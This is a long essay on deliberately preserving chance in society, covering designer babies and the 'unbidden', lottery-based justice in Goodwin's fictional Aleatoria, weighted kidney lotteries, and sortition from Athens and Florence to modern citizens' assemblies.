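# Keeping Chance on Purpose: Lotteries and Randomness in Designed Societies

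## What the unbidden is and what it means to keep chance on purpose

In his *Atlantic Monthly* essay *The Case Against Perfection*, which he expanded into a book in 2007, the American political philosopher Michael Sandel (2004) argued that parents who set out to design their children lose an "openness to the unbidden". The unbidden is whatever comes to people without their choosing or controlling it, such as a baby's sex or an ear for music. The phrase came from the theologian William F. May, who served with Sandel on the President's Council on Bioethics. In *What's Wrong with Enhancement*, a paper for the council, Sandel recalled that May had used the words during a discussion of reproductive cloning.

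Sandel objects to the attitude of parents who design their children. They show a "drive to mastery", a wish to bring nature under the will, and they stop seeing talents and children as gifts. Hauskeller (2011), in *Human Enhancement and the Giftedness of Life*, takes this to mean that enhancement harms the enhancer even when it does not harm the enhanced person. Sandel does not rest his case on the usual objections about safety, fairness and freedom. Better technique may one day remove the worry about safety. Some athletes have always had better genes than others, and nobody thinks this spoils the contest. Nor do designing parents take away a child's freedom to choose its own nature, since no child ever had that freedom, and a child whom nobody designed is at the mercy of what Sandel calls the genetic lottery.

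Sandel does not object to medicine, because healing lets a child's natural capacities flourish, or to ordinary upbringing. Parents owe a child both what May calls accepting love, which affirms the child as it is, and transforming love, which seeks the child's good. Sandel objects when the urge to transform crowds out acceptance, and he thinks this has already happened to some extent among pushy parents with tutors and tennis camps.

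Sandel expects a society of designers to lose humility first. Parents care deeply about their children but cannot choose what kind they get. This teaches them to live with the unexpected, a habit Sandel values well beyond the family. Chance also limits what people are responsible for. A basketball coach today can blame a player for standing in the wrong place for a rebound. Once players can choose their height, the coach can also blame them for being too short, and parents will have to answer for every trait they selected or failed to select.

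The remaining loss is solidarity, the readiness of the lucky to share with the unlucky. Sandel's first argument concerns insurance. People pool their risks because nobody knows who will fall ill, so the healthy end up paying for the sick without having to feel any duty toward them. If a genetic test could reliably predict each person's health, those with good prospects could leave the pool, and premiums for everyone else would soar. His second argument concerns desert. Successful people who see their talents as good luck have a reason to share what those talents earn, while those who believe they made themselves will think they owe nothing and may come to regard people at the bottom as unfit. Sandel admits that this second danger is more speculative, and he supports it with examples rather than a study of what people come to believe.

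Leon Kass, who chaired the council and shares Sandel's distrust of enhancement, still found the idea of giftedness unhelpful. Kass pointed out that nature also gives people smallpox and malaria, so people cannot decide whether to accept something just because it is given. Hauskeller answers that a gift must also be good for the person who receives it, and that person cannot have earned it or had a right to it. A healthy body qualifies and a disease normally does not. This answer works, but it requires knowing that a thing is good before calling it a gift, so being unchosen cannot be what makes it good. Sandel needs a narrower claim, that some good things lose part of their worth when somebody arranges them.

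When Sandel wrote, parents could choose a child's sex by sorting sperm or testing embryos, and could screen embryos for some genetic diseases. The start-up Nucleus Genomics now says it can screen embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict height, eye color and intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) reports that the promise of smarter and healthier children has divided scientists, and that professional organizations have called it premature and reckless. Such matters used to be left to chance by default, because nobody could predict or control the result. As prediction and control improve, less is left to chance, and keeping some of it becomes a decision.

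### Unbidden to whom

Sandel tends to treat the unbidden and the unpredictable as one thing. The Oxford philosopher Guy Kahane (2011), in *Mastery Without Mystery*, separates them. Chance in the sense that matters here is whatever lies outside our control, whether or not it is random or surprising. The sunrise is unbidden because no one controls it, but it is also perfectly predictable. Kahane counts necessary truths as the deepest case of the unbidden, since nobody can make two plus two equal five. Ordinary conception mixes control and chance. Parents choose a partner and often the time, and they expect, and like, some family resemblance.

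Kahane also distinguishes between relatively and absolutely unbidden events. If a distinguished speaker cancels at the last moment, the cancellation is *relatively* unbidden, because the organizers neither chose it nor could control it, but the speaker did choose it. An event is *absolutely* unbidden when it results from nobody's agency at all. Kahane argues that if God exists, nothing is absolutely unbidden, because some agent is behind everything that happens. The Moravian Church, a Protestant movement, at one time used lots to decide even whether a couple should marry. Its members believed that the lot expressed God's good will rather than chance, so they were accepting something unbidden only relative to themselves.

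The losses Sandel describes fall on different people. If parents select a girl for musical talent, the talent is as unbidden to her as if it had come by luck, because she did not choose it. She has the same reason to think that she did not earn it. Sandel's argument about desert therefore applies fully to people who enhance themselves, but much less to people whom others have enhanced. Her parents did choose the talent, so they have lost the occasion for humility that Sandel hoped parenthood would provide. And if what matters is that the girl should be nobody's product, then her talent must be absolutely unbidden, meaning that nobody chose it.

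Kahane thinks that acting to preserve the unbidden is nearly self-defeating. He also sees a general presumption in favor of control, at least for people who do not believe in a divine plan. He reasons that an outcome is more likely to be good if someone who aims at the good controls it, and that leaving it to chance would suggest it does not matter. Anyone who wants to keep chance on purpose therefore needs to explain what the chance is good for.

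### Random in fact, or random as far as anyone knows

An outcome is objectively random if nothing fixes it in advance. It is epistemically random if nobody concerned can predict it, whether or not something fixes it. *Taming Chance* (1987), a pair of lectures by the political theorist Jon Elster on the use of lotteries in personal and public decisions, illustrates epistemic randomness with an example from a 1619 treatise on lots by the English clergyman Thomas Gataker. Two travelers disagree about which road to take, so they decide to follow the flight of the next bird that crosses their path, or the turn that a stranger riding ahead of them happens to make.

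Natural necessity governs the bird, Elster remarks, and the stranger turns on purpose, so neither event is much like the roll of a die. But neither traveler has special knowledge of the bird or the stranger, or influence over them, so as far as both know, each road is equally likely. Elster holds that this may be enough for them to see the procedure as fair. In Kahane's terms, the bird's flight is absolutely unbidden and the stranger's turn only relatively so, yet the two serve the travelers equally well because shared ignorance is enough to settle a quarrel of this kind.

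Epistemic randomness depends on what a particular person knows, so it ends for whoever learns more, whereas with an objectively random event there would be nothing further to learn. A traveler who recognized the stranger and knew where he lived could propose the bet and win it. In Sandel's insurance example, the genes that dispose a person to an illness are there long before the illness. A test changes only what people know, and that is enough to break up the insurance pool.

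### Ways of keeping chance

People who draw lots intentionally hand a decision to a mechanism that has no intentions. Elster takes this observation from Gataker and calls the decision to randomize a higher-order decision. This report uses the term second-order choice, meaning the choice of how to reach an outcome rather than the choice of the outcome. Somebody must also decide beforehand which result of the draw goes with which option, such as heads for the left-hand road and tails for the right. Elster notes that people can't keep using further draws to decide this, so at some stage a person simply has to pick.

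At a February 2002 meeting, recorded in the President's Council on Bioethics' *Human Cloning 7* (2002), Sandel described an odd case of such a choice. Infertile couples go to a clinic that clones babies but assigns them at random, and no couple takes home the one it cloned. Sandel compared this with a woman who conceives in the usual way and then takes a pill that selects her child's sex, height, strength and intelligence. He thought the pill more objectionable, although it involves no cloning, because parents at the clinic do not know which child they will get, so the mystery remains and the hubris is absent. Gilbert Meilaender, another member, replied that the comparison leaves out what cloning does to the relation between the generations. The comparison also leaves out that every baby in the clinic is a copy some couple ordered, so somebody chose the child's genes even though the draw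 makes the child unbidden to the parents who raise it.

In an equal lottery, everyone in the pool has the same chance. The United States long ran one for H-1B visas, which let employers hire skilled workers from abroad. The yearly limit is 65,000, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees, and when registrations exceeded it, the immigration service drew at random. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, each person had the same chance regardless of job or wage until a new rule took effect on February 27, 2026.

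That rule turned the draw into a weighted lottery, which gives stronger claims a better chance. According to The National Law Review, a registrant receives one to four entries in the pool, depending on which wage level the offered salary meets for the occupation. A well-paid engineer now has better odds than a badly paid one, but the badly paid one may still be chosen instead.

In a partial lottery, only candidates who pass a test or reach a certain rank enter the draw. Elster reports that several countries have sometimes admitted students to high schools, universities and professional schools this way, and Sandel has since proposed the same for elite American universities. Sortition is the use of a lot to choose people for public office or a deliberative body. Athens introduced it for jurors in the fifth century BC. Jury selection and the military draft are the two major uses of the lot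 that Elster could find in modern Western societies.

Designers can also add randomness to an otherwise deterministic algorithm. For example, a program that scores job applicants and forwards the top ten could instead forward the top eight and two chosen at random from the rest.

The last way to keep chance is not to interfere, which requires no device. A couple whose clinic tests their embryos for a serious disease could ask it to ignore sex when choosing which healthy embryo to implant. They would be leaving the child's sex to chance by choice, whereas their grandparents had no alternative.

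### The goods at stake

Fair treatment is the good people most readily associate with a lottery. In a passage Elster quotes, Augustine imagines having something indivisible to give and two people who come for it with equal need and equal claims. He says one could not act more justly than by choosing between them by lot. Gataker's example of the travelers suggests that epistemic randomness can be enough for fair treatment, provided neither party can foresee or steer the result.

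Freedom from another's will is a different requirement. At the January 2002 meeting of the President's Council on Bioethics, transcribed in *Human Cloning 1* (2002), the legal philosopher Robert George asked why parents do not own their children, since people ordinarily own what they deliberately make with their own resources. He answered that a child is an end in itself and should not be a product of manufacture. This objection has little to do with unpredictability. A child nobody designed would not be a product even if a geneticist could predict every feature, and the objection would still apply to a designed child whose design surprised everyone except the designer.

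Sandel treats two kinds of humility as one. The humility of successful people rests on knowing that their talents are not wholly their own doing, which may be true even if someone else arranged those talents. The humility of parents depends on their lack of control over the child. Neither attitude follows automatically from the facts, since many people who owe a great deal to luck still take the credit.

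At the January meeting, May chiefly had surprise in mind. May said that parents expect the baby from the advertisement and then "we get this prune." May called a child the ultimate stranger, an immigrant from the future, and said that learning to be open to such strangers is a lasting moral task. Charles Krauthammer, a columnist on the council, likewise valued the randomness and contingency that make each person unique, and compared a child in this respect to a crafted object rather than a mass-produced one. Surprise requires an outcome that the person concerned did not foresee, but someone else may have planned it, as friends do with a surprise party.

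## The case for sharing goods and burdens by lot

The most complete design for a society run by chance is Aleatoria, a fictional country of the near future that distributes most goods by lottery. The political theorist Barbara Goodwin opens *Justice by Lottery* (1992) with a fable about it, then argues for the idea in earnest. Veselá (2009), in *¿Justicia por lotería?*, goes through the fable in detail, using the second edition of 2005. Aleatoria is the former United Kingdom, now a republic of 200 million people, which adopted the Total Social Lottery as its constitution after years of political and social chaos. Some earlier utopias also used lots, such as Thomas More's, where people swap houses by lot every ten years. But most writers of utopias want people to arrange the good society deliberately, and H. G. Wells, who despised casinos and public lotteries, put them on an island of incurable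 liars. Goodwin keeps the unequal jobs and incomes of modern society but repeatedly moves people among them by lot.

### How the Total Social Lottery works

The Total Social Lottery consists of several draws. One fills the national, regional and local governments with "Lotreps", who serve for five years. Others staff juries, the police, the army and ordinary jobs, so an Aleatorian may spend five years in a mine or cleaning up toxic waste and then move on to something more pleasant. Another draw, held every five years, assigns Lifestyle Packages, which set a person's income and type of house regardless of how well they work.

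Other draws distribute scarce luxuries and the right to have a child, which in Aleatoria is also an obligation. In the Penal Lottery, offenders draw tickets for lighter or heavier punishments. Repeat offenders enter a harsher draw, where the worst ticket is a death sentence.

Aleatoria does not distribute everything by lot. Everyone gets food vouchers, free education and health care, and two domestic robots. Aleatoria selects suitable young people for jobs that need long training, and they keep those jobs for life, apart from short spells of ordinary work assigned by lot. People choose their own friends, clubs and churches. The Aleatorians dropped an early plan for a Sexual Lottery because people would miss emotional stability and slip out to see former partners they had fallen in love with.

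Goodwin limits the damage of a bad draw with a rule called blocking, under which nobody may draw the same ticket twice and Lotreps cannot return to office. Goodwin also suggests that nobody should have more than two bad tickets in a row. The design needs such rules because chance alone would spread bad tickets unevenly. Suppose that a fifth of all tickets are bad, and that each person enters ten draws between the ages of 20 and 70. People then have two bad terms on average. But if the draws are independent, about 11 percent of people will never have one, and about 12 percent will have at least four, which means twenty years or more. About 5 percent will have three or more bad terms in succession. The limit on runs protects this last group, but it does not stop anyone from drawing four or five bad tickets at intervals. The ban on repeats helps more if there are only a few kinds of bad job,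 because a person can then use them up.

Blocking is a form of rotation, which Goodwin distinguishes from pure chance. In a passage quoted on the sortition blog Equality by Lot, Goodwin says that rotation respects people's wish to be sure of certain things, whereas a lottery rests on the assumption that they also want surprise and risk. The passage also makes a more modest proposal than the fable. Once a society has met basic needs and properly filled its highly specialized jobs, it could distribute the remaining jobs and scarce luxuries by a modified lottery or rotation.

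Veselá objects that the exceptions to the lottery bring back human judgment. Somebody has to decide which tickets are bad, which jobs need a specialist and who is suited to one, and Goodwin mostly leaves this to the society's opinions and tastes. That is true of Aleatoria, but every lottery needs people to decide who is in the pool and what the prizes are. It matters more whether those people will be subject to the result. An official who classes mining as a tolerable job may draw it at the next round, but a specialist who helps decide which jobs count as specialized doesn't face that risk. Veselá's objection is hard to answer in the specialist's case.

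### Goodwin's reasons

According to Veselá, Goodwin thinks that theories of justice based on need, desert or merit lack good foundations and reflect their makers' ideologies. Goodwin also assumes that people have broadly similar abilities, needs and wants, and that most of them could do most jobs. If so, nobody has a permanent claim to the better positions. Over an average lifetime, repeated draws should give everyone a mixture of society's good and bad things. The assumption of similar needs is the weakest part of this argument. Aleatoria makes no special provision for physical disability, so a person who cannot climb stairs gets the same guaranteed basics and the same chances in the housing draw as everyone else.

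The argument from corruption does not depend on that assumption. If a computer assigns jobs at random and nobody tampers with it, officials cannot sell them as favors. Goodwin adds that people enjoy variety and risk, and that consenting to take part gives them the sense of control they also want. But Aleatorians born after the founding never consented, and people who enjoy risk usually want to choose what they risk. *Barbara Goodwin’s Justice By Lottery*, a review on the blog Equality by Lot, interprets the fable as a dystopia. The Aleatorians suppress free speech because dissent would threaten the rule of the lot, and the reviewer finds the forced move every five years as oppressive as tyranny.

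The same review highlights Goodwin's principle of reflexive reciprocity: "Submit to what you choose and only choose what you would submit to." Goodwin uses this variant of the Golden Rule to explain the book's epigraph from *King Lear*, in which Lear imagines a judge and a thief changing places. A judge who might be on trial next year has a selfish reason to sentence fairly.

### Why an equal chance can be fair

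None of this yet explains why a random share would be just, rather than only incorruptible. *The Equality of Lotteries* (Saunders 2008), which defends allocating school places by lot in the English city of Brighton and Hove, starts from two people with equal claims to something they cannot divide or take in turns. A relevant standard, such as need or ability, cannot decide between them, because it only measures the strength of their claims, which is equal. An auction could decide, perhaps with the winning bid used to compensate the loser. Saunders thinks this would do for a casket that two people find on a beach, but not for an organ or a school place, because the rich would outbid the poor. The remaining option is a lottery, which gives both people an equal chance as a surrogate for satisfying their claims equally. Saunders considers it second best, and suspects that people feel uneasy about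 lotteries because they really want the same good education for everyone.

A natural lottery sometimes works as well as an organized draw. Two parents may agree that the father will name a boy and the mother a girl. If something valuable fell from the sky, and nobody could predict where it would land, "finders keepers" would be fair and would save the trouble of a draw.

Saunders rejects natural lotteries that depend on who people are. He imagines a school with one place left, two equally good applicants, one white and one black, and a rule that gives the place to the white child. The economist John Harsanyi proposed that people judge policies as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. Judged that way, the rule looks like a coin toss, because each applicant has an equal chance of being either child. Saunders answers that real applicants already have a skin color, so the black child can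 reasonably reject the rule.

Living near a good school is a less obvious case. It may look like luck to the child, but parents choose where to live, and houses near good schools cost more. Anyone who knows what the parents earn can make a fair guess at who will get in. Saunders therefore prefers an artificial draw wherever people suspect that the natural one is biased. This is a strong argument for lotteries, and it also shows that an advantage isn't fair just because the person who has it didn't choose it. A child doesn't choose her parents' address, just as she doesn't choose her ear for music, but other children can still object when school places depend on the address.

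### Ten kidneys and twenty patients

Most people who want the same job or the same kidney do not have exactly equal claims, and some lotteries allow for this by weighting the draw. Elster reports that when the state of Georgia gave land to settlers by lot in 1832, orphans, Revolutionary War veterans and other favored groups had two chances, while ordinary citizens had one. Equality by Lot (2020) says that Goodwin dismisses weighted draws as "impure", but it favors them and suggests that modern computing and AI have made them practical.

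The best-known argument for lotteries comes from the philosopher John Broome, and Piller reconstructs it in *Treating Broome Fairly*. Broome defines a claim as a duty owed to the person herself, as distinct from other reasons for giving her something. On his account, fairness concerns only how people's claims fare relative to one another, and it requires "that claims should be satisfied in proportion to their strength". If two people have equal claims to one indivisible good, it is therefore perfectly fair to give it to neither. Piller's example is two children who would each rather stay at home than see the other's choice of outing win a draw. Usually, though, wasting the good would be worse than the unfairness, as when a doctor can treat only one of two patients, so somebody should get it. A lottery then recovers part of the lost fairness, because it treats the two equally until the result.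 Economists dispute whether someone who maximizes expected utility can consistently prefer a lottery for this reason. Saunders (2010), in *Fairness between competing claims*, argues against Broome that fairness cannot be purely relative.

Saunders thinks that having a chance of a benefit is itself a benefit. According to Piller, Broome does not regard a chance as a small portion of the good. Broome's view is easier to defend, since someone who loses a draw for a kidney gets nothing she can use. She can say only that her claim received the same consideration as the winner's.

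Elster tests the idea of proportional chances on ten kidneys and twenty patients. Ten patients are old and would live five more years with a transplant, while the other ten are young and would live twenty more. If the strength of a patient's claim depends on the years gained, in proportion, a young patient's claim is four times as strong as an old one's. Each old patient should therefore have a 1/5 chance of a kidney and each young patient a 4/5 chance, which add up to the ten available kidneys (10 × 1/5 + 10 × 4/5 = 10).

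An ordinary weighted draw with these odds could, by luck, give most of the kidneys to the old. Elster's remedy is to stratify the lottery by holding a separate draw within each group, with two kidneys for the old and eight for the young. Every patient keeps the same chance as before, but the number of kidneys each group receives is now certain. The transplants yield 2 × 5 + 8 × 20 = 170 years of life, compared with 200 if all ten kidneys went to the young.

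Elster tentatively rejects even the stratified draw. Once a society has agreed to go by need, he finds it perverse to refuse two very needy people and treat two others who need the kidney much less. He also doubts that such a scheme could last, because the two young patients who lost the draw would see it as a monstrous injustice that they should each lose twenty years so that someone else could have five.

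Broome could reply that if all ten kidneys go to the young, the old patients' claims count for nothing, and he holds that stronger claims must not simply override weaker ones. His own example involves a much smaller difference between claims. Two people who need food equally each have a 50 percent chance of getting it. If one then becomes very slightly less needy, it is hard to believe that fairness now gives him no chance.

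Piller compares the unfairness of giving the weaker party no chance with the unfairness of letting the weaker claim win. At odds of 51 to 49, giving the weaker party no chance is more unfair, so there should be a lottery. At 90 to 10, Piller would simply satisfy the stronger claim, and he points out that Broome himself recommends lotteries only for claims that are equal or roughly equal. The kidney patients' odds of 80 to 20 are closer to the second case, so on Piller's reading Broome could agree with Elster. Lazenby (2014) takes a stricter view in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, arguing that fairness in the outcome always comes before any fairness that a lottery might add.

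This all assumes that years of life are the right measure. Piller notes that if people have a claim to a reasonably long life, the young have the stronger claim, but if people have a claim to medical treatment when they are ill, all twenty have equal claims and should get equal chances. Elster's argument is convincing for a society that has settled this question. Where people cannot agree on it, a lottery looks much better, and Elster accepts lotteries when there is no reliable way to compare what people need or deserve.

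### What to tell the losers

Spiekermann (2021), in *Good reasons for losers*, asks what anyone could say to a person who loses a fair draw. He thinks the odds must have been fair and it must also be true that the loser could easily have won. To show that the second condition adds something, he uses the lotteries Dutch universities once held for oversubscribed courses. In his example, two people now aged 50 need the same indivisible good, and an official awards it to whoever had the lower number in the university lottery. The numbers were random and everyone has forgotten them, so the odds are even.

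The loser went to Groningen because of his number. With a lower number he would have studied in another city, made other friends and perhaps become quite a different person. It is little comfort to him that this other person would have won. If the official tosses a coin instead of using the numbers, the slightest nudge could have changed the result, and the same man would have received the good. Spiekermann thinks the coin shows the loser more respect and spares him the discovery that his hopes were empty from the start. Saunders requires less and accepts even a coin that has already landed under someone's hand, provided nobody knows which way up it is.

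By Spiekermann's test, what Sandel calls the genetic lottery treats its losers badly. Nobody can tell a woman with a hereditary illness that she could easily have had different genes, because a different egg and sperm would have produced someone else. But an Aleatorian who draws work in the mine could easily have drawn a better job the same morning. In this respect, a deliberate draw is better than natural chance.

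A reviewer of political theorist Peter Stone's book on lotteries, *The Luck of the Draw*, argues in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that a justified lottery can still lead to an injustice. A patient cannot reasonably stay out of a draw for treatment, so if she loses, she suffers bad luck that she had no real way of avoiding. Aleatorians cannot stay out of their draw either, and those who lose it still have to go down the mine.

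Losing to chance is not necessarily easier than losing to a better candidate. Elster cites a study of the American draft lottery in which the men who lost tended to think less of themselves afterwards. He also doubts that introducing chance just to protect people's self-respect can work. Suppose a teacher grades fifty papers correctly and then lowers one A in ten to a B at random, so that the students with real Bs can tell themselves they were unlucky. Some of those students would insist on seeing the correct grades. Elster calls self-respect a by-product, meaning that people cannot bring it about by acts meant only to produce it. An employer who draws lots to avoid the cost of careful screening may spare the applicants' feelings, but only because the lottery has another purpose.

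### Who would learn a trade?

The greatest practical difficulty with Aleatoria is that nobody has a reason to prepare for a post assigned by lot, a point Elster makes about random assignment in general. Suppose a trade takes two years to learn and each person has a one in fifty chance of drawing it. Anyone who trains beforehand will waste the effort forty-nine times out of fifty, while anyone who waits for the draw will spend the first two years of a five-year term learning the job and leave it three years later.

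Elster expects the same trouble with research grants. Peer review is expensive and unreliable, so a draw among today's applications might do little harm, but the applications would change once researchers knew that grants were awarded at random. He suspects this is also why, as far as he knows, no society has had a rule that whole estates pass to one heir chosen by lot. Such a rule would be fair to the children and keep the farm whole, but none of them would grow up learning to run it.

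Lotteries also remove some bad incentives. Men have maimed themselves to escape military service, which is pointless if the army drafts by lot regardless of fitness. Applicants can waste years collecting the work experience that earns them points for medical school. Elster thinks whether this benefit outweighs the lost incentive to prepare depends on how honest people are and how complicated their society is. Renaissance Florence probably gained by drawing lots for short terms of office, because its officials would otherwise have enriched themselves or strengthened their factions. A technically advanced country of 200 million people has much more to lose when nobody prepares.

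Goodwin's exemption for specialists deals with the worst of this, but it creates another problem. Veselá points out that becoming a specialist is a way to avoid five years in the mines. Young Aleatorians would therefore compete for training places awarded by human judges, and the winners would form an elite not chosen by lot. For everyone else, the main incentive is the threat of having to live on a Minimum Lifestyle Package, the penalty for becoming notorious for laziness. This gives miners a reason to avoid being the laziest on their shift, but no reason to excel. People also have little reason to repair a house if it goes back into the draw the next year.

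The draw for income does more damage here than the draw for jobs, because it removes the link between effort and reward in every ordinary job at once. A draw for unpleasant work that anyone can learn in a week does little harm, since nobody would have trained for it anyway. This fits the historical record in Elster's survey, where societies have used lots mostly to assign public duties and burdens and less often to hand out scarce goods. Goodwin's more modest proposal, with a guaranteed minimum and a draw or rotation for unspecialized jobs, is much easier to defend than the Total Social Lottery.

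### The goods that Aleatoria offers

Fair treatment is the most secure of the goods Aleatoria offers, at least among people whose claims are about equal. Aleatoria also gives people some freedom from the will of others, because no employer or official chooses who must clean up the toxic waste. The lottery protects the person chosen from favoritism, but she still has to do the work. Life there also includes some surprise, though it comes on a five-year schedule.

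Solidarity should also grow, for the reason Sandel gave about insurance. People who do not know which package they will have next have a reason to make the worst one bearable. The specialists are an exception because they know they will never spend five years in the mines, so they resemble the healthy people who leave Sandel's insurance pool.

Sandel and Robert George worried most that a child would become someone's product, and Goodwin's design does not try to prevent this. Her lottery for parenthood decides who will have a child, but not what the child will be like. A couple who won could still choose an embryo for its height and intelligence, and they would have no more opportunity than other parents who design their children to learn humility from a child they had not chosen.

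## The case for filling offices by lot

Aleatoria also chooses its government by lot, a practice with real history for Goodwin to draw on. Every other way of filling an office gives somebody the power to decide who rules. Kings appoint, parties nominate and voters elect, so people who want an office for themselves or a friend know whom to flatter, pay or threaten. Under sortition nobody has that power, so the person chosen doesn't owe anyone for the office.

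Aristotle listed choosing officials by lot among the hallmarks of democracy, whether for all offices or for "all but those which require experience and skill" (Gresham College lecture, 2024). Demont (2010), in *Allotment and Democracy in Ancient Greece*, argues that the practice was originally aristocratic and religious, and that democracy gradually took it over. Parker (2011), in *Randomness and Legitimacy in Selecting Democratic Representatives*, points out that whether a draw makes a government democratic depends on who is eligible and on how the people selected then relate to everyone else. A yearly draw held only among nobles, for example, could leave the rest of the city no freer.

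### The Athenian machine and the Florentine bags

Athens drew lots for its council and for all its officials except the generals and a few magistrates who needed special qualifications. Elster explains that the Athenians thought almost everyone was competent to hold the other offices. They also chose juries by lot, using the kleroterion, a stone slab with rows of slots and a tube at the side.

Aristotle described how Athens drew its jurors, and IntraText has a translation of his account. Each tribe put out ten lettered chests, and every man who wanted to serve dropped his ticket into the chest with the same letter. A servant shook the chests, and the archon, the presiding magistrate, drew one ticket from each. Each man whose ticket was drawn then hung the others from his chest in the column with the same letter. The Athenians chose these ticket-hangers by lot because a permanent one might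 have tampered with the results.

Each machine had five columns, so the tickets formed rows of five. The archon poured black and white dice into the tube and let them out one at a time. If the first die was white, all five men in the top row served, and if it was black, all five went home. The next die decided the next row. If a machine held twenty full rows and the court needed 25 men from it, the archon would put in five white dice and fifteen black ones, giving every man a one in four chance of serving. But two friends whose tickets hung in the same row would serve together or not at all.

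According to *Praxagora's Court Reform and the Kleroteria*, jurors were allotted through three or four stages of drawing, all meant to prevent dishonesty, though some look redundant. The draws did at least make it very hard to know in advance which jurors to bribe.

Fourteenth-century Florence was divided between an oligarchy and the guilds, with factions inside each, and it used the lot to calm these conflicts. It replaced its government, the Signoria, every two months. According to Elster, the system worked roughly as follows in the third quarter of the century. Every three years, various bodies nominated candidates, usually several thousand. A committee of 144, most of whom the existing government had appointed, voted on each candidate in secret, and approval required a two-thirds majority. Officials put the approved names into bags and drew from them every two months, setting aside anyone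 who had recently held office or whose close relative had. They used up the oldest bags first, so the members of one government could have been approved by different committees.

This partial lottery protected only the last stage. A faction that controlled the 144 could still decide whose names went into the bags, but not who would govern in a particular spring, so it did not know which future officeholders to bribe. The city also never revealed who had passed the vote. Elster thinks the hope of being drawn one day kept many citizens from making trouble, including some whom the committee had already rejected. Those men had no chance, but they did not know it, so epistemic randomness was enough to keep them loyal.

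In the early fifteenth century, Leonardo Bruni granted that the draw had ended the struggles over elections. But he complained that it also put many unworthy people in office, since people judge candidates less carefully when those candidates may serve at some uncertain future time than when they are filling a post now. Worse, it "extinguishes any motivation for prudent conduct", because men protect their reputations when they must compete openly. Elster divides this second complaint in two. Before the committee of 144 voted, good behavior counted for less because the committee paid less attention to it. After the vote, nothing a candidate did could change his chance of being drawn.

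Florence later filled nearly half of the government from a second set of bags, which held names the oligarchy had selected from its own ranks. The system then lasted another century. It was stable partly because it gave back to the oligarchs some of the power that the lot had taken from them.

### Why choose without reasons?

The political theorists Oliver Dowlen and Peter Stone have given the most influential modern account of the value of drawing lots. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) summarizes their view that a draw decides between equally acceptable options without letting illicit reasons influence the choice. An official choosing between two qualified candidates, one of them his cousin, can nearly always find a respectable reason to prefer the cousin, and may even believe it. Telling him to ignore the family connection helps only if people trust him to do so.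 A draw removes the need for that trust because no reason, good or bad, can affect the result.

A lottery ignores good reasons as well as bad ones, so the argument for it holds only when the options are already equally acceptable. People have to use reasons to decide who is fit for the post before they draw lots. The Athenians could choose their council by lot because they considered nearly every citizen fit to serve on it, but they elected their generals because they thought fewer were fit to command. Stone adds that an unpredictable result makes bribery harder, as the Florentine guilds had found.

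The eighteenth-century philosopher William Godwin, whom Parker quotes, called sortition "contemptible cowardice", and Parker reports a more recent worry that it trivializes important issues. Parker replies that it can be rational to set reasons aside when selecting officials. This is convincing for a jury, where everyone can see why neither side should pick the jurors, but less so for a legislature, because voters believe they have good reasons for preferring one candidate to another.

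### Guerrero's lottery legislatures

Alexander Guerrero, a philosopher at Rutgers University, thinks voters are wrong to put so much faith in those reasons. He proposed replacing elected legislatures with randomly selected ones in a 2014 paper and worked out the details in his 2024 book, *Lottocracy*. He argues that policy is extremely complicated, and that a single vote is so unlikely to matter that it is rational for voters not to study it. In *The Promise and Peril of Single-Issue Legislatures* (2020), he says that officials who followed such voters closely would make bad decisions. He thinks it more plausible that voters' ignorance frees officials from scrutiny, which makes them easy for powerful interests to capture.

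The philosopher Niko Kolodny describes the design in *Lottocracy*, his review of the book for Boston Review. Twenty legislatures of 450 people would each handle one policy area, such as water quality and access. Members would serve for three years, and a third of each legislature would be replaced every year, so the country would draw 3,000 new legislators annually. Service would be voluntary. Guerrero suggests paying members at least $100,000 a year, or 1.1 times their usual income if they earn more than that.

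Only members in their second or third year would choose each legislature's agenda, from proposals submitted by advocacy and citizens' groups. The legislature would then hear from experts, advocates and people affected by the policy, deliberate, and vote. Critics worry that twenty separate legislatures would pass laws that clash or compete for the same money, and that they could not bargain across subjects. Guerrero answers that institutional design can plausibly solve these problems, and the book proposes further assemblies to coordinate the twenty.

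*Lottocracy* (Greene, 2026), another review of the book, reports Guerrero's estimate that a citizen would have a roughly 12 percent chance of serving at some point in her life. Nearly all of that chance would have to come from bodies chosen by lot other than the twenty national legislatures. Each year about four million Americans reach adulthood and the legislatures would have 3,000 places to fill, so fewer than one in a thousand people would ever sit in one.

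### Citizens' assemblies as they are

No country has replaced its parliament this way, but many governments now convene citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected people study a question for several days or weekends and make recommendations. *From Projects to Permanence* (MacDonald-Nelson, Terry and colleagues, 2026) counts over 1,000 worldwide, of which only around 25 are institutionalized, usually by law or regulation. Mehr Demokratie's *When sortition becomes an institution* counts 56 permanent or recurring structures, but includes bodies that are only partly random and cities that simply repeat the exercise every year.

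Nearly all citizens' assemblies can only advise. Ireland's assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion led to constitutional change, but only after voters approved it. The German-speaking region of Belgium has gone further than most since 2019. Its permanent Citizens' Council, made up of people who have served in earlier assemblies, chooses topics, convenes new assemblies and checks what politicians have done with the recommendations, but a former chair of the council insists that the system is not a parallel parliament. In 2026 South Korea launched a permanent national assembly on climate policy, and New Caledonia made permanent a 24-member body that advises its Congress, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Permanent citizens' assemblies worldwide*.

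Bürgerrat's *2025 review* (2026) reports that in three German municipalities, residents vote in a binding referendum on an assembly's climate proposals. Elected politicians do not always welcome such assemblies. Löw-Beer (2025) recounts in *Citizens' Assemblies Strengthen Parliaments* that Julia Klöckner, the president of the German parliament, defended closing its unit for citizens' assemblies by arguing that they diminish parliament's power.

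### From the invitation to the panel

Because most people decline to serve on a panel, organizers begin by inviting a large random sample of the population. The German city of Aachen, for example, contacted 3,500 people in 2025 to fill 56 places. Those who accept form a pool of volunteers. According to *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026), if each volunteer had an equal chance of selection, the panel would tend to be older and better educated than the public. Organizers therefore set quotas for features such as age, sex, education and region, and a computer program draws a panel that meets all of them.

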